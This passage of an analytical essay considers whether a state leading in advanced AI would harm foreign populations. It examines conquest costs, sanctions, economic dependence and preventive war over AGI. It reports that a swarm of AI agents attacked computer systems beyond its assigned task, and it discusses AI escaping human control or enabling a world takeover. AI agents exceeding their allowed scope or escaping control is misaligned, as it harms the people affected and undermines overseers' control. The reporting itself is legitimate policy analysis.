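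In the same essay, Amodei proposes legal limits on governments armed with AI, but most of them protect a government's own citizens. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans, but accepts that there is a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries. If Kenya and the United States both adopted such rules, Kenyans would be protected from their own government but not from the American one. Amodei does want courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, but American weapons would be overseen by American courts and legislators. *The Adolescence of Technology*, another of his essays, sets a broader moral standard. The Decoder reports that it asks democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, though democracies would judge for themselves whether they had met that standard.

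Anthropic's *2028* compares two futures. In the one Anthropic wants, American models lead Chinese ones by 12 to 24 months, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. The paper says foreigners would benefit from faster economic growth and access to AI that respects civil liberties. It proposes talks with China on AI safety and says Anthropic hopes for peaceful relations. It treats an "overwhelming AI advantage" as a way to deter other countries' aggression, but it proposes no limit on what the United States could do with that advantage and no way to enforce one.

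Anthropic warns that Beijing would gain significant influence over countries that relied on Chinese data centres. By the same reasoning, Washington would gain influence over nearly everyone in Anthropic's preferred future, where American AI is the backbone of the global economy. An early example came a month after the paper appeared, when the US government ordered the company to cut off its foreign customers' access to its newest models.

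"Contain and Verify", a proposal by a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that reaching powerful AI first would not end the competition. If China later built AI that could disrupt American nuclear command even a small percentage of the time, the United States would be in danger however good its own AI was. The United States would therefore have to stop China from ever reaching certain abilities, and check that China had stopped trying. China has the same interest in limiting American AI, so the proposal favours treaties that would let each side verify that the other was not building AI with those abilities.

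This is the only plan centred on enforcement, and it offers the rival concrete limits on the United States. It contains no direct commitments to third countries, though they would benefit if the treaties prevented a war. But methods for verifying that a country isn't building AGI hardly exist yet. According to the proposal itself, China might also yield only to a dominant American lead, and a United States with such a lead would have little reason to let Chinese inspectors in.

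Other analysts doubt that Washington and Beijing could or should agree to anything so strict. Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and expects each country to reduce risks for its own reasons. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could amplify a state's power, which is also a strong motive to cheat. The two governments now hold a formal dialogue on AI safety, but Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* describes it as narrowly focused on cybersecurity.

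Keeping a lead is also in tension with getting the rival to cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing AI development without sacrificing the American lead, while trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China in order to get a deal that limits both countries. If Salib is right, the United States may have to choose between a deal and a permanent lead.

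RAND promises the least in its 2026 strategy, "Freedom of Action". According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the strategy aims to secure American geopolitical advantage while ensuring that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence with some control over its future. Because so much about that transition is uncertain, RAND advises the United States to keep its options open by investing now in AI safety, in sharing AI's benefits, in tools for verifying possible agreements, and in preparing government and society for disruption.

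The options would affect foreigners very differently. Under what RAND calls Co-Development, the United States would build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that included China. Under Dominance, it would lead and suppress everyone else's development. Under Deterrence, it would halt its own most advanced work and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes. RAND says that acting alone may be sensible if the United States can gain a decisive strategic advantage and thinks it can keep it. Foreigners would get some of the benefits if Washington followed RAND's advice on sharing. But RAND's strategy could not give them a dependable promise of restraint, because it is designed to avoid committing the United States too early. The verification tools would help to enforce an agreement only if Washington chose to make one.

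### A world government by default

All these plans assume that the leading state, or the coalition around it, decides how far its power over others extends. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) questions this, arguing that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government whatever its founders intended.

The project would first have to decide whom its AGI obeys, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If the AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate more than 99 percent of the economy, build an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from developing a competing system. The board would then decide what happened to the world, including whether to give power back to other governments. Forethought calls these abilities speculative and says that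 everything depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the improvement in AI is.

A board in this position might still find it unprofitable to rule Kenya, so the objection doesn't refute the four premises. But Kenya's self-government would depend on the board's permission, which any later board could withdraw. The board would also have to guard permanently against a competing superintelligence, which could appear anywhere with enough chips. That would mean supervising research and computing in every country, which is already a large part of governing them.

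Nuclear inspection gives some reason for optimism. International inspectors have checked nuclear plants around the world for decades without taking over the countries they visit, so permanent supervision of one technology need not grow into general rule. However, those inspectors work for an agency with many member states and no army, while an AI project's inspectors would work for the most powerful organisation on Earth.

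Forethought's remedy is to have a coalition of democracies run the project instead of a single government, under a temporary arrangement that the members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began this way. Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and credible reassurances that nobody would later violate their sovereignty. Forethought doesn't want to give every country a vote, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept it and partly because it thinks the gain in moral diversity would be small. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. That may be a fair way to compare the range of values in power, but the second step adds most of humanity, who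 would otherwise have no vote.

Rivals would find it hard to believe reassurances that a leading AI project could later break. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, therefore looks to mutual restraint and assurance during the transition instead of threats of preventive war. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a way to avoid having a leading state. Governments would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, let dozens of companies around the world catch up, and deliberately leave their own computing power open to destruction by one another. If a state tried to pull ahead, others could then destroy its data centres before its lead became decisive.

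## The case that a leading state would harm foreign populations

The case for restraint depends on conquest being expensive and trade being profitable. People who expect a leading state to harm foreigners mostly think advanced AI would make conquest less expensive, trade less profitable, or both. They make four independent arguments.

### A takeover that costs almost nothing

The simplest argument is about opportunity. It comes from the reader who told Panickssery that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence would obviously take over the world. The reasoning is:

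1. A large enough lead in AI would make taking over the world cheap, safe and nearly certain to succeed.
2. A state takes whatever it can get on those terms.
3. Therefore a state with such a lead would take over the world.

Aschenbrenner defends the first premise in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. It killed 292 people on the coalition's side and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI might fit a century of military research into less than a decade. He expects the advantage to defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors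 would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

He warns that authoritarian governments could use such power for "world conquest", but he is much less sure that they would. He admits that he doesn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence. His reasons for fearing otherwise include the tens of millions of deaths under Mao, the detention of a million Uyghurs, mass surveillance, threats against Taiwan and the party's wish for a world order centred on China. The first three are evidence of how the party treats people it already rules, and only the last two are about foreign policy.

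The Gulf War is an awkward precedent for the second premise, because the coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army and then stopped, leaving Saddam Hussein in power. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that occupying Baghdad would have been expensive and dangerous, as the United States found out after 2003. But then the war isn't evidence of what states do when they can conquer at almost no expense or risk. No other war is either, because no state has ever had such a chance to rule everyone.

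Panickssery doubts that China is aggressive, but suggests that all countries may become aggressive once they are rich and strong enough, which would be a more general reason to accept the second premise. In 1895 a European could have dismissed the United States as a country with almost no army that had barely left its own continent, but soon afterwards Americans were dismantling European empires. Similarly, only the lack of a powerful navy may have limited China's ambitions.

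That theory would apply to the United States too. Aschenbrenner writes that it will be difficult for "anyone" to resist the temptation to use superintelligence against opponents. Yet he expects a victorious United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal. Washington would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs, and they would accept limits on dangerous technology. The adversaries would by then be unable to enforce the promise, so anyone who accepts the second premise should expect Washington to break it. Trusting the promise means believing that something, such as American political institutions, can stop a state from making an easy conquest, and in that case the second premise is false.

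### The missing steps in Amodei's warning

Amodei makes a similar forecast about China in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which is mostly about slowing AI down. He writes that progress has been drastically faster since the summer because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He is also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he fears that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

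Under his plan, AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic has already committed to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei fears China getting ahead in AI, so he argues, in a passage Bauschard quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects. He agrees with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Bessent had said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Amodei writes that even if the Chinese projects kept control of their AI, they would be able to "militarily dominate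 democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he calls Amodei's reasoning an "incomplete link chain", a term from debating, because it goes from a Chinese lead to military domination and omits most of the steps between. A country can lead in language models and trail in robotics or cyber defence. To dominate anyone with drones, China would have to turn a better model into a better drone, find the minerals, energy and factories to build it in large numbers, and get it to the battlefield. The drones would then have to overcome the defenders' countermeasures, and the advantage would have to last beyond the next American model release.

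Missing steps matter because each one adds a chance of failure. If there were five independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. Amodei could reply that a one-in-three chance of Chinese military domination is still intolerable, and that the steps aren't independent because very capable AI would help with all of them. Even then, he would have shown only that China could dominate democracies, and the quoted passage gives no reason to think that it would.

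Some of Bauschard's missing steps also support Amodei's argument. China manufactures more than any other country, so with better models it could soon have large numbers of better drones. The United States would find it harder to turn a lead in models into a lead in weapons. The need for factories is therefore more reassuring about an American lead than a Chinese one.

Another of Bauschard's objections, which is harder to answer, is that Amodei warns AI may escape human control but assumes, when he discusses China, that the same systems will obey the state. If AI stays weak enough to control easily, factories, alliances and logistics will still decide wars, but if it becomes powerful enough to make them irrelevant, the government that built it may not control it. There may be a range of capability in between where AI can defeat a foreign army and still follows orders. Iraq's army lost to better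 sensors, bombs and jets, so technology can defeat an army without being able to escape human control. Nobody knows how wide the range is for AI, or how long a leading state's systems would stay in it.

### Soldiers that cannot refuse

Conquest and repression have always needed large numbers of people. Some of those people refuse, desert or talk to journalists, and when they die, their families may turn against the war. If machines took their place, a government could order things that it couldn't get people to do. Amodei, quoted by Panickssery, writes that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator programming a robotic army and police force to be "perfectly obedient", which would end the risk of coups and revolts. A foreign occupier could use the same machines.

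History gives some reason to doubt that human conscience was ever much protection. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese government later imprisoned him. His troops took part in the crackdown under another commander, and at least hundreds of people were killed. At My Lai in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saved some Vietnamese villagers by landing between them and American soldiers, but the soldiers had already killed hundreds. Soldiers may also be more willing to shoot foreigners than their own neighbours.

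Refusals can still save lives when they come late. Thompson's report led his commanders to stop the killing at My Lai that day. A robot army might also let a government commit an atrocity without the witnesses it must expect when it needs thousands of people to take part.

Machines may disobey too, as OpenAI's agents did, but that kind of disobedience wouldn't protect anyone. The agents ignored the limits of their task to succeed at it, and a soldier who did the same would be more dangerous to civilians. Foreigners would be safer only if the AI reliably refused to harm them, and a government planning a conquest would not buy such an AI.

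Armed drones allow a partial test of the argument. Their human operators can still refuse orders, but they sit thousands of miles away, so an enemy can shoot down American drones without killing any Americans. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, studied whether this lower risk makes Americans more willing to use force. They note that support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as American casualties rose. If the public dislikes war mainly because of American casualties, drones should make war more popular.

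The theory behind their work starts from bargaining. Suppose two countries disagree over something worth 100, and the stronger one would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war over it. If a war would cost each side 20, the stronger country can expect 50 from fighting (70 minus 20). The weaker country can expect 10 (30 minus 20), so it will give up as much as 90 to avoid a war. Any deal that gives the stronger country between 50 and 90 is therefore better for both than fighting. If drones cut the stronger country's cost from 20 to 2, it can expect 68 from a war, and the range of acceptable deals shrinks to between 68 and 90. The least the weaker country must give up to avoid a war rises from 50 to 68.

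In The American Prospect, Walsh described an early experiment on why people support drone strikes. Existing polls asked only whether people approved of drones. Walsh wanted to know whether people support the strikes because they keep American troops safe, seem likely to succeed, or kill few civilians. He recruited 1,248 Americans online and randomly assigned each of them a made-up news story about planned military strikes on terrorists. When randomly assigned groups read stories that differ in one detail, a difference in their support is probably due to that detail. But the volunteers weren't a representative sample of Americans.

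For the book, Walsh and Schulzke used a further series of experiments, run by the polling company YouGov, to study casualties, the aims of a strike, harm to civilians and moral hazard (here, the worry that people accept more risky wars when they don't bear the risk). They conclude that drones have had "important but nuanced" effects on support for force. This is some evidence for the argument, but it falls well short of showing that Americans will support any war that is safe for Americans. The experiments concerned a country's use of force against militants, and a public that accepts strikes on terrorists might not accept the occupation of Kenya.

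Drones can also kill fewer civilians per strike than the weapons they replace, because they can watch a target for hours and strike when fewer bystanders are near. But a government that finds strikes easy may order more of them, so total civilian deaths may not fall.

The argument applies to democracies as well as dictatorships, and may apply more strongly to democracies because dictators already had less to fear from grieving families. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei, in his January essay on AI risks, also warned of abuse within democracies. He called for great caution about autonomous weapons and for "guardrails for everyone".

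### People with nothing to sell

Foreigners have had some protection from harm because powerful states wanted their labour and their business. A factory owner who needs workers likewise has a reason to keep them alive and reasonably content, even if he cares nothing for them. Foreigners would lose this protection if AI and robots did nearly all the work.

Suppose a bank in Chicago replaces its call centre in Manila with software. The workers lose their wages, the shops they used lose customers, and the Philippines buys fewer American goods. Today that would worry American exporters. But if robots mostly made things for their owners and for other robots, the loss of Filipino customers would hardly matter to anyone in the United States.

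A leading state that doesn't need foreigners' work would be more likely to neglect them than to attack them. It would have no reason to enslave them, and ignoring them would be cheaper than sending an army. The danger of attack is greatest where people live on land or minerals that the state wants, because it would still have a reason to take the land but would have lost an economic reason to spare the inhabitants.

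One objection is that AI currently depends on a great deal of foreign labour and material, which might give foreign populations some leverage. In an October 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt point to minerals from Congo and Indonesia, and to workers in Kenya and the Philippines who label and filter training data for a few dollars an hour. But they compare this arrangement to a plantation economy, in which poor countries supply the raw materials and then buy back the finished product at a higher price. The workers' usefulness hasn't given them much bargaining power, and better AI may soon label its own data. Minerals will probably stay valuable for longer, but the benefit goes to whoever controls the mines, and miners often don't.

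Poor countries could in principle become valuable again by building their own AI, but few have the means. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, argues that people outside the two leading countries deserve a say in what AI is for and how governments regulate it. He cites estimates from Epoch AI, which Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) summarised. According to these estimates, the countries outside the two powers together got only 18 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026. The United States got about 72 percent, or roughly 75 times as much per person as those countries. Some of the US capacity serves foreign customers, so the gap in use is smaller. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt think a country without a certain minimum of energy, capital and computing power can't compete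 at all.

A stronger objection is that advanced AI would make the leading state rich enough to support foreigners at little cost, even if it no longer needed them. If its economy grew to 100 times the size of today's American economy, it would produce about $3,000 trillion a year. One percent of that, divided among the 6.5 billion people outside the United States and China, would give each person about $4,600 a year, roughly twice what Kenya now produces per person.

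Whether foreigners got the money would depend on how generous the leading state was, and governments already differ greatly in how much they give. Panickssery says France gives 0.8 percent of its output in foreign aid and China gives 0.07 percent. In the same example, the French rate would give each person about $3,700 a year and the Chinese rate about $320.

### Dependence without conquest

Foreign populations might come to depend on the leading state even if it no longer needed them. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue that the United States and China have each built what future historians may see as a new type of empire. They define an empire as a power with authority over large territories and many peoples without their explicit consent. In their view, the two countries can make everyone who wants advanced AI dependent on them without forming alliances or coercing anyone.

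Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt begin with the scarcity of the best AI. For decades, companies could copy software almost for free and run it on cheap chips. But the best AI needs enormous amounts of energy, minerals, advanced chips and capital, so only a few American and Chinese firms can produce it. Foreign governments use it to run public services, though they can't inspect it, and foreign businesses build products that depend on access the supplier could reprice or cut off overnight. The three writers compare this with Britain's power in the nineteenth century, which they think came less from territory than from control of coaling stations, shipping routes, telegraph cables and the financial system that world trade depended on.

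Dependence could lead to extraction. Suppose Kenya's hospitals and tax office run on American AI, and replacing it would cost $2 billion. The supplier or the American government could then demand concessions that would cost Kenya slightly less than $2 billion, such as higher fees, mining rights or votes at the United Nations. Kenya would lose less by agreeing than by refusing, even if the United States sent no troops.

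But dependence on foreign technology becomes domination only when leaving would be ruinous and the supplier uses that to extract wealth or control policy against people's will. Kenya chose to buy the AI and may be better off for it, just as many countries welcomed American protection after 1945. (The historian Geir Lundestad called the resulting order an "empire of invitation".) The American order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 shows that a government can stop the supply, but it wasn't extraction, because Washington didn't ask the foreign users for anything in return.

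Other countries may also have ways to avoid such dependence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concedes that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but argues that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency". The economist Andrew Watt complains that the Foreign Affairs essay barely mentions Europe, and asks whether Europe could keep chokepoints of its own so that its dependence wouldn't be fatal. The obvious example is ASML, because if the Dutch government could stop the supply of its chipmaking machines, Washington would have a reason not to cut off the Netherlands.

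In *The Two Empires of AI*, Tugendhat and Ahlberg set a more demanding standard for sovereignty. They say a country must be able to design, train, run and secure powerful AI systems, not just have access to them or build applications on them. That seems too strict, since most countries can't build airliners and still govern themselves. A country needs only enough leverage that cutting it off would hurt the supplier. But that leverage could disappear if one state got far ahead, because the leader could learn to make its own chipmaking machines and no other supplier would have AI of similar quality.

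The history of empires is another objection. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt find that the empires that lasted longest relied on informal cooperation with local elites, while those that relied heavily on violence tended not to last. They also note that empires often fail because holding distant territory exhausts them. In their view, a great power can hardly pay for technological leadership, global military commitments and generous welfare at home together. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest, more than the $874 billion it spent on defence.

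Watt replies that debt isn't a crushing burden for a government that borrows in a currency it issues. Very fast growth from AI would also give the government more to spend, so a lack of money may not restrain a leading state for long. The finding about violence is more useful for predicting what such a state would do. It suggests that a state that wanted lasting power would make foreign populations dependent on it rather than massacre them. Dependence would be much better for those populations but might be harder to end.

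### When conquest becomes cheap

Advanced AI could change the gain from conquest as well as the losses from occupation, reduced trade and expected retaliation. Conquest is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the combined losses, and in the earlier example the gain was 100 and the losses were 160.

Suppose that robots now police the conquered country, so occupation costs 10 instead of 60. Foreigners have little left to sell, so the lost trade costs 10 instead of 50. The leading state can disarm almost everyone, which reduces the chance of retaliation from 10 percent to 2 percent. Retaliation would still do 500 in damage, so its expected cost falls from 50 to 10. The total is

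10 + 10 + 10 = 30

With a gain of 100, conquest is now profitable by a wide margin. But if AI also makes foreign labour and land nearly worthless, the gain might fall to 20, and conquest would lose money again.

| Situation | Gain | Costs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest is expensive | 100 | 160 | −60 |
| Conquest is cheap and the country is valuable | 100 | 30 | +70 |
| Conquest is cheap and the country is nearly worthless | 20 | 30 | −10 |

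The low cost of lost trade rests on the assumption that foreigners' work is worth little, so a gain of 100 would have to come mostly from something else, such as minerals, land or a military position. The countries in the most danger would be those whose territory is valuable and whose people the leading state doesn't need.

A government's motives matter more as its losses from conquest fall. Suppose those losses are 30, the material gain is 20, and the government also values the glory of ruling at 15. Its total gain is 35, so it conquers. Now suppose that conquest would also inflict losses of 1,000 on the foreigners, and the government cares about their losses 1 percent as much as its own. This adds 10 to the losses it counts, for a total of 40, and it leaves them alone. When its own losses would have been 160, neither motive would have changed the decision. A government's restraint in the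 past, when conquest would have brought it heavy losses, is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave once those losses became small.

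## How containing a rival can end in harm to its people

Both predictions about a leading state can come true, because a government that wants only to stop a rival from threatening it might take measures that kill the rival's civilians or provoke a war. It might also come to believe that it could never be safe until the rival's government was gone. Most of this happened in Iraq between 1990 and 2003.

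### The sanctions on Iraq

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with it. After the Gulf War, the council kept the ban to make Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Medicine was exempt, but Iraq paid for its imports by exporting oil, and until late 1996 it could legally sell almost none. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites an Iraqi health ministry analysis suggesting that health funding fell by 90 percent during the 1990s. Sanctions weren't the only cause of Iraq's poverty, since income per person had already fallen by 57 percent between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran.

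In a survey published in 1999, UNICEF and the Iraqi government reported that the death rate of children under five had more than doubled in most of the country. Critics of the sanctions took this to mean that about half a million children had died. Other estimates varied widely. According to *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*, Blacker and colleagues attributed between 380,000 and 480,000 child deaths from 1991 to 1998 to the war and the sanctions, while Mason and colleagues found at most 68,000 excess deaths from 1991 to 1996.

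The half-million figure is almost certainly wrong. Surveys conducted after the 2003 invasion, without the involvement of Saddam Hussein's government, found no large rise in child deaths during the 1990s. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that his officials had rigged the 1999 survey.

Yet at least one senior American official defended the sanctions without disputing the figure. In 1996 a television interviewer asked Madeleine Albright, then the US ambassador to the UN, whether the deaths of half a million Iraqi children were worth it, and she replied that "we think the price is worth it". She later regretted the answer, and a single remark in an interview is weak evidence of policy. But it suggests that a government can come to accept a very large number of foreign deaths in order to contain a rival.

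### How many people sanctions kill

In The Lancet Global Health, Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) estimated the effect of sanctions on death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. Governments tend to sanction countries already in trouble, where more people might have died anyway, so the economists gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones in measurable ways. They also found no significant sign that death rates had begun to rise before the sanctions.

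One study estimates that sanctions raise the death rate of children under five by about 9 percent and that of people aged 60 to 80 by about 2 percent. The effect grows with time. Economic sanctions raised infant mortality by about 6 percent in the first three years and by more than 10 percent after the sixth. The study also estimates that sanctions the United States or the European Union imposed without the UN caused about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 percent confidence interval: 368,000 to 761,000). Some estimates of annual war deaths, including civilians, are about as high.

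There are two reasons to doubt the total. Reweighting can correct only for differences that researchers have measured, and governments that are about to wreck their own economies may also be more likely to face sanctions. As a further check, the economists used countries' disagreement with the United States and Europe in UN votes to predict sanctions. This works only if such disagreement affects death rates solely through sanctions, but governments hostile to the West may also get less Western aid and investment.

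It is also odd that the economists found no evidence that UN sanctions raise mortality, since the sanctions on Iraq were imposed by the UN and were among the harshest in history. Other economists have found that UN sanctions do shorten lives.

The size of the total is also a problem. The 564,000 deaths amount to 3.6 percent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, so those countries must have had nearly 16 million deaths a year, more than a quarter of the world's. Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Cuba and North Korea account for only a small part of that. Most of the rest must have occurred in countries under much lighter sanctions, where applying an average effect may greatly overstate the deaths that sanctions caused.

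The effect of sanctions is hard to settle even for a single country. Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles argue that most of Venezuela's fall in income came before the sanctions and that the decline didn't speed up afterwards. Rodríguez (2026) replies in *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela’s Collapse* that both claims are false and that the three disregard oil prices.

But even if the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, sanctions would be killing about 56,000 people a year, many of them small children. Weisbrot (Los Angeles Times, 2025) thinks governments favour sanctions over war partly because nobody can film the victims of sanctions the way they can film the victims of an air raid.

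### Deaths that a government accepts

One way to tell intended harm from foreseen harm is to ask whether the policy would still work if it did not hurt civilians. Some sanctions would not, because the governments that impose them hope that suffering will turn people against their rulers, which makes the harm intended. A ban on selling chips to China would slow the Chinese army just as well if Chinese hospitals had all the chips they wanted, so any harm to patients is a side effect.

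Whether the suffering is intended or a side effect matters less to the patients. A side effect can still be mass harm if it is large enough and the government knows about it. The distinction does help predict whether a government will agree to exceptions. A government that has no use for the suffering should be willing to exempt hospitals, as long as the exemption is easy to provide and hard to abuse.

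Advanced AI could make the side effects of containing a rival much larger. About 11 million people die in China each year. If AI led to treatments that prevented 5 percent of those deaths, a one-year delay in getting the treatments would result in about 550,000 more deaths.

Whether that would count as harm depends on how the leading state caused the delay. If it merely declined to give away its AI, it would leave the Chinese as they were, which is at most neglect. If it stopped them from building similar AI themselves, or from buying it from a willing seller, it would take away something they would otherwise have had. It could still sell them the medicines without sharing the AI that discovered them, because the medicines, unlike the AI, have no military use. A state that blocked the AI and also withheld the medicines, knowing how many people would die, would be doing mass harm, even if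 it considered the policy containment.

Delaying a rival's economic growth would also cause deaths, because growth pays for clean water, food and doctors. These deaths would be harder to count and easier to ignore. A defender of containment could argue that the delay prevents a war in which far more people would die. That might justify the policy, but the people who died because of the delay would still have been harmed.

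### Why the weaker side might attack

A rival that expects to be at another state's mercy may act before that happens. Political scientists have two main explanations for how this leads to war between states that would both prefer peace.

The security dilemma arises because one state's defensive steps can look like preparations for attack to another state. For example, the United States might build AI that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can fix them. The same AI could find flaws in Chinese software, and China can't tell which use the United States intends. If China responds by building its own, the United States faces the same uncertainty.

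Inspections could in principle reassure both sides, but they would also expose each country's military and economic secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look very closely to tell them apart.

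Even a state that knew a rival's intentions perfectly would still find it hard to trust a promise that the rival could later break without punishment. This is called the commitment problem. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Western governments may have been sincere in 2003, but eight years later they had different leaders and aims.

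A simple example shows how the problem can cause a war. Suppose a leading state and its rival divide something worth 1 in each of ten periods. If they fought now, the rival would have a 40 percent chance of winning, and the winner would keep everything for all ten periods. Fighting would cost each side 1. By attacking now, the rival can expect

0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3

But the leading state is about to build AI that will leave the rival almost helpless. From the second period on, the rival won't be able to hold out for more than 0.05 per period. Even if the leading state let it have everything in the first period, peace would be worth only

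1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45

The rival will therefore attack unless it can count on receiving about 0.22 in each of the nine later periods, which would raise the value of peace to 3. The leading state has good reason to promise this much.

| Outcome | Rival gets | Leading state gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 3 | 5 |
| Peace, and the promise is kept | 3 | 7 |
| Peace, and the promise is broken | 1.45 | 8.55 |

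The leading state does better by keeping its promise than by fighting. But once it has the AI, it can gain another 1.55 by breaking that promise. The rival can foresee this, so it attacks, although a believable promise would have left the rival no worse off and the leading state better off.

Nuclear weapons can change the result. If each side lost 3 in a war, the rival could expect only 1 from attacking, so it would put up with even the broken promise. A country that wanted to stop a nuclear power from building superintelligence would therefore look for a way to attack that it thought wouldn't lead to nuclear war.

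In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think China or Russia might attack American data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, believing that Washington wouldn't risk its own cities by replying with nuclear weapons. They also consider the possibility of a limited attack with tactical nuclear weapons.

Katzke and Futerman mainly dispute the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence. People who make this argument usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman reply that if these assumptions are right, America's nuclear-armed adversaries would see an American project as a threat to their existence. The project would be nearly impossible to keep secret, because it would need huge data centres and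 a great deal of electricity. Tight security could even make war more likely, since a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to destroy it.

They nevertheless think the two sides can avoid a race, because each would rather hold back if the other does too. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each government enough confidence to hold back.

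This optimistic result depends on assigning a low value to winning alone. Katzke and Futerman do so because the winner would have risked a war, might lose control of its AI, and might have its own government taken over by the few people who controlled the AI. But a government that dismissed those dangers might value winning alone at 15, and it would then race no matter what its rival did.

### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

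*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms, but that states are more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

That finding matters to the people of a rival country because the leading state is the one trying to preserve a monopoly, so an attack would more likely be against the country that is catching up. The leading state could sincerely call the attack containment, since it would want only to destroy some data centres and might have no interest in governing anyone.

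RAND's version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, lists four things that affect the risk of a preventive attack. As quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, they are the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

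Clark concludes from this that officials who take AGI more seriously may be more likely to start a war over it. But telling them less about AGI would leave them unprepared for it.

Leaders might start a war because they falsely believe that a rival will soon be able to disarm them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI will not let any country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. He reasons that nobody could test such an attack in advance, and that the defender could use decoys, keep its systems off the internet and find other ways to deliver its weapons. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders who fear a rival is about to acquire this ability may attack whether or not the ability is real.

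Governments are already being urged to think about such attacks. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Data centres have also become targets in ordinary wars, as when Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

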